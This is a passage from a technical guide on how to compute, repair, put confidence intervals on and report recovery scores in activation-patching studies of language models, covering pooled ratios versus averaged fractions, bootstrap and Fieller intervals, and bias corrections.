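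Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits, says that one can also justify averaging fractions statistically if the denominators stay away from zero and the numerator varies more where the denominator is larger. If a head restores about 40% of every gap, with scatter proportional to the gap, then every prompt's fraction is equally informative and the plain average is the most precise estimate (own derivation). Franz found that studies typically don't report checking for this pattern.

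Another option is to weight each restoration score by its absolute value so that near-zero scores don't dilute strong effects, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does in studying how language models count characters. For the four earlier prompts, with fractions of 0.30, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.60, this gives 0.44, compared with a per-prompt average of 0.41 and a pooled score of 0.36. For the dataset with one fraction of 50, it gives 28 (own calculations). If the fractions come from single prompts, this weighting magnifies the effect of small gaps, whereas pooling reduces it.

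### Why a small-batch average answers neither question

A batch average with eight prompts per batch estimates the share that a component restores in a typical group of eight prompts. Few researchers want to know this, and it depends on the batch size. In the running example with gamma-distributed gaps, the expected score is 0.413 for batches of 8 and 0.403 for batches of 32, regardless of dataset size.

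Ogliore and colleagues describe a case where this kind of average changed a scientific conclusion. Iron-60 is a radioactive isotope whose past presence in a meteorite would point to material from a nearby star. Earlier researchers had measured grains of the Krymka meteorite by averaging 100 or 200 isotope ratios, one for each measurement cycle. They inferred between 1.0 and 1.8 atoms of iron-60 for every ten million atoms of iron-56. Each cycle had only 15–100 counts of the isotope in the denominator. When Ogliore and colleagues added up the counts before dividing, the estimate was no longer distinguishable from zero. In patching, a batch of prompts corresponds to a measurement cycle, but averaging the ratios can give either a higher or a lower result than dividing the totals.

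A batch average has a clear meaning if each batch is a group of interest, such as the prompts from one template. The code should then form the groups explicitly, because a change to the data loader could otherwise change what the average measures.

### Computing the scores

To compute the pooled score, the code keeps running sums of the effects and the gaps and divides once at the end:

```
total_gap = 0
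total_effect[c] = 0 for every component c

for each batch of prompts:
    clean = logit difference of the clean run, per prompt
    corrupted = logit difference of the corrupted run, per prompt
    total_gap += sum(clean - corrupted)
    for each component c:
        patched = logit difference with c patched, per prompt
        total_effect[c] += sum(patched - corrupted)

for each component c:
    pooled[c] = total_effect[c] / total_gap
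```

The code adds up batch sums rather than batch means, so a short last batch needs no special treatment. The running totals should be in 32-bit or 64-bit precision even if the model runs in bfloat16. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so adding a gap of 0.9 to a total of 256 would leave it unchanged (own calculation).

Some libraries expect a metric that is already normalized. In that case, the code can compute the baseline in a first pass and reuse it:

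```
first pass:
    D = mean of (clean - corrupted) over all prompts

second pass, for each batch:
    score[c] = mean(patched - corrupted) / D

at the end:
    average the batch scores, weighted by number of prompts
```

Attribution patching is simpler if you differentiate the plain logit difference, add up the estimates and divide the sum by the total gap. If the metric includes a division, the code must treat the gap as a constant. Otherwise, the gradient also measures how the denominator would change.

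Saving the effect of every component on every prompt is usually practical. For 1,024 prompts in 32-bit precision, these values take about 0.6 megabytes for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and about 133 megabytes for all 32,491 edges (own calculations). If the gaps are saved too, one can compute either average later, for any batch size, without rerunning the model.

### Repairing saved results

A batch-averaged score is repairable if the script logged each batch's recovery fraction r_cb, mean gap D_b and number of prompts n_b:

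P_c = (Σ_b n_b × D_b × r_cb) / (Σ_b n_b × D_b)

The formula uses the same total-gap weights as the earlier correction for a short last batch. Suppose a batch of 64 has a mean gap of 3 logits and a fraction of 0.40, and a batch of 40 has a mean gap of 1.5 logits and a fraction of 0.70. The total gaps are 192 and 60 logits, and the total effects are 76.8 and 42 logits. The pooled score is 118.8 / 252 = 0.47, whereas the plain average of the fractions is 0.55.

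If the script added a known constant to every denominator, replacing D_b with D_b plus that constant in the formula's numerator undoes this. Clipping can't be undone, because a fraction clipped to 1 could have been 1.1 or 50.

If only the batch fractions were saved, a researcher can't compute the pooled score from them. When both gaps are positive, fractions of 0.40 and 0.70 are compatible with any pooled score between those values, depending on each batch's share of the total gap. But the gaps don't depend on the component, so the researcher can recover them by repeating only the clean and corrupted runs. That takes two runs per prompt, instead of the 146 needed to redo the patching for every head in GPT-2 small. This works only if the researcher can reconstruct the batches, for example from a saved random seed.

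If the script saved only the final average, the gaps can give a range for the score but not its exact value. This range follows from the earlier limits on A_c / P_c, which apply to components with no negative effect in any batch. For example, if two equal-sized batches have gaps of 2 and 6 and the average is 0.50, the score is between 0.25 and 0.75.

Batch logs can't be used to recover the per-prompt average unless each batch held one prompt.

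### Intervals for a ratio

The simplest way to get a confidence interval for a pooled score is a paired bootstrap. It draws N prompts from the dataset with replacement, keeps each prompt's effect and gap together, recomputes both sums and divides. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. Shih and colleagues used this method. Their score of 0.824 for the steering vector in Llama has an interval of 0.596 to 1.084, which extends further above the score than below it.

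If the prompts come from a sample of templates and the conclusion is meant to cover other wordings, the code should resample whole templates instead of prompts. Otherwise the interval will probably be too narrow.

Dividing every effect by the fixed baseline D and using the ordinary standard error of the results gives the right score but ignores the uncertainty in D. Franz calls this the zero-variance method and warns that it often understates the error. In patching it can also overstate the error, because effects and gaps may rise together. The table shows the running example with 1,024 prompts, a mean gap of 3, a pooled score of 0.40, and standard deviations of 1.5 for the gaps and 0.6 for the effects (own calculations).

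| Correlation between effect and gap | Standard error of the pooled score | Standard error with D treated as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0088 | 0.0063 |
| 0.5 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 0.9 | 0.0028 | 0.0063 |

The standard error of the separate fractions isn't appropriate for the pooled score either. In Franz's simulations, intervals based on averaged fractions were reliable in fewer cases with 500 observations than with 20, because larger samples narrowed the intervals but left them centred on a biased value. Trimming the extreme fractions reduced the scatter but not the bias.

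When the total gap is positive, pooled scores rank components by their mean effects, so comparing two components doesn't require a ratio. A paired test on the differences y_1i − y_2i is enough to test their order (own derivation).

### When the denominator is uncertain

The bootstrap works well only if the mean gap in the denominator is clearly different from zero. Shih and colleagues checked that their denominator was positive in every resample. Franz's rule for 95% intervals is that the standard error of the mean denominator should be less than a third of the mean. Both models in the steering study meet this rule, since their published intervals imply standard errors of about 5% of the mean for Qwen and 9% for Llama (own calculations). The two checks are similarly strict, because at Franz's limit about 3 of 2,000 resamples would have a negative denominator if the mean gap is normally distributed.

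Fieller's interval doesn't need this condition. It contains every candidate value ρ for which the mean effect minus ρ times the mean gap is not significantly different from zero. Let ȳ and d̄ be the two means, s_y² and s_d² the squared standard errors of those means, and s_yd their covariance. A value ρ is in the interval if

|ȳ − ρ × d̄| / √(s_y² − 2ρ × s_yd + ρ² × s_d²) ≤ t,

where t is about 1.96 for a 95% interval in a large sample. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation for the limits.

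For the running example with uncorrelated effects, Fieller's interval is 0.383 to 0.418, and the usual linear approximation gives 0.383 to 0.417. The methods differ much more on a task where the model is near chance. Suppose 64 prompts have a mean gap of 0.5 and a mean effect of 0.2, with the same standard deviations as before. The pooled score is still 0.40, but with t = 2 Fieller's interval is 0.09 to 1.74, and the approximation gives −0.02 to 0.82 (own calculations). In one published dataset that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while the limits from the other methods were all below 10.

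If the mean gap is not significantly different from zero, Fieller's method gives a confidence set that contains either all values outside some range or every possible value. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) suggests that such results are the main reason practitioners avoid the method. But the results are correct, because the data put little or no constraint on the ratio. Franz cites a theorem that any method that always gives finite limits can have a true confidence level far below the stated one. Reporting only the components or tasks with finite intervals brings back the same problem. In this case, a patching study should report raw effects in logits.

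Hwang's modified bootstrap resamples the expression on the left of Fieller's inequality instead of the ratio. It can also produce infinite limits. Franz recommends it when the means are not close to normally distributed.

### Bias corrections

The pooled score is itself slightly biased as an estimate of the ratio in a larger population of prompts. Statisticians have several corrections for this. Beale's estimator multiplies the ratio by

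(1 + s_yd / (ȳ × d̄)) / (1 + s_d² / d̄²).

Tin's replaces this factor with 1 + s_yd / (ȳ × d̄) − s_d² / d̄², which is nearly the same when both terms are small. The jackknife recomputes the ratio with one prompt left out at a time and uses the changes to estimate the bias. In machine learning, *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) follows Tin in deriving a bias correction for a measure of how well a model's predicted probabilities match its accuracy.

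Bias corrections are seldom worth the trouble in patching, because the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of prompts. In the running example with uncorrelated effects, Beale's correction changes the score from 0.4000 to 0.3999, while the standard error is 0.009. Franz leaves the corrections out of the guide because they don't seem to perform much better than the plain ratio. Ogliore and colleagues recommend Beale's estimator only when the remaining bias is too large for the hypothesis under test. With ten prompts, gaps whose standard deviation equals their mean, and effects unrelated to the gaps, the bias would be roughly 10% of the score (own calculation). If the dataset is a fixed benchmark and the claim is only about those prompts, there is no bias to correct.

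The Hartley–Ross correction to the average of fractions requires the mean effect and the mean gap. Anyone who has both for the whole dataset can compute the pooled score directly by dividing the mean effect by the mean gap.

### What a paper should state

A paper should state where in the calculation the division happens, preferably with a formula that shows the sum over prompts. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* does this in words by reporting "the arithmetic mean of the recovery rates". If the denominator changes from batch to batch, readers also need to know the batch size, the prompt order and how the last batch was handled.

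A paper should report the mean gap in logits, along with its standard deviation across prompts, the smallest absolute gap and the number of negative gaps. Readers can then convert pooled scores into raw effects and judge how much the choice of average could matter. The paper should also state whether it used any clipping, floor or exclusion. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* states that it doesn't clip recovery and that no gap is below a given size.

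A paper can describe its scores completely in two sentences, such as "Each score is the total patching effect over 1,024 prompts divided by the total baseline gap over the same prompts (mean gap 3.0 logits, standard deviation 1.5, smallest absolute gap 0.2, no negative gaps). We computed intervals from 2,000 resamples of the prompts."

Researchers who report more than one measure should choose the main one before seeing the results, as Shih and colleagues did with their scoring. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* reports rank recovery in the main text and percentage recovery in an appendix. Heimersheim and Nanda advise keeping all patching results in one table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. The pooled score, the median fraction and the 10th and 90th percentiles can each have a column. Publishing the effects and gaps for every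 prompt alongside the table would let readers check whether a component's rank depends on the average.
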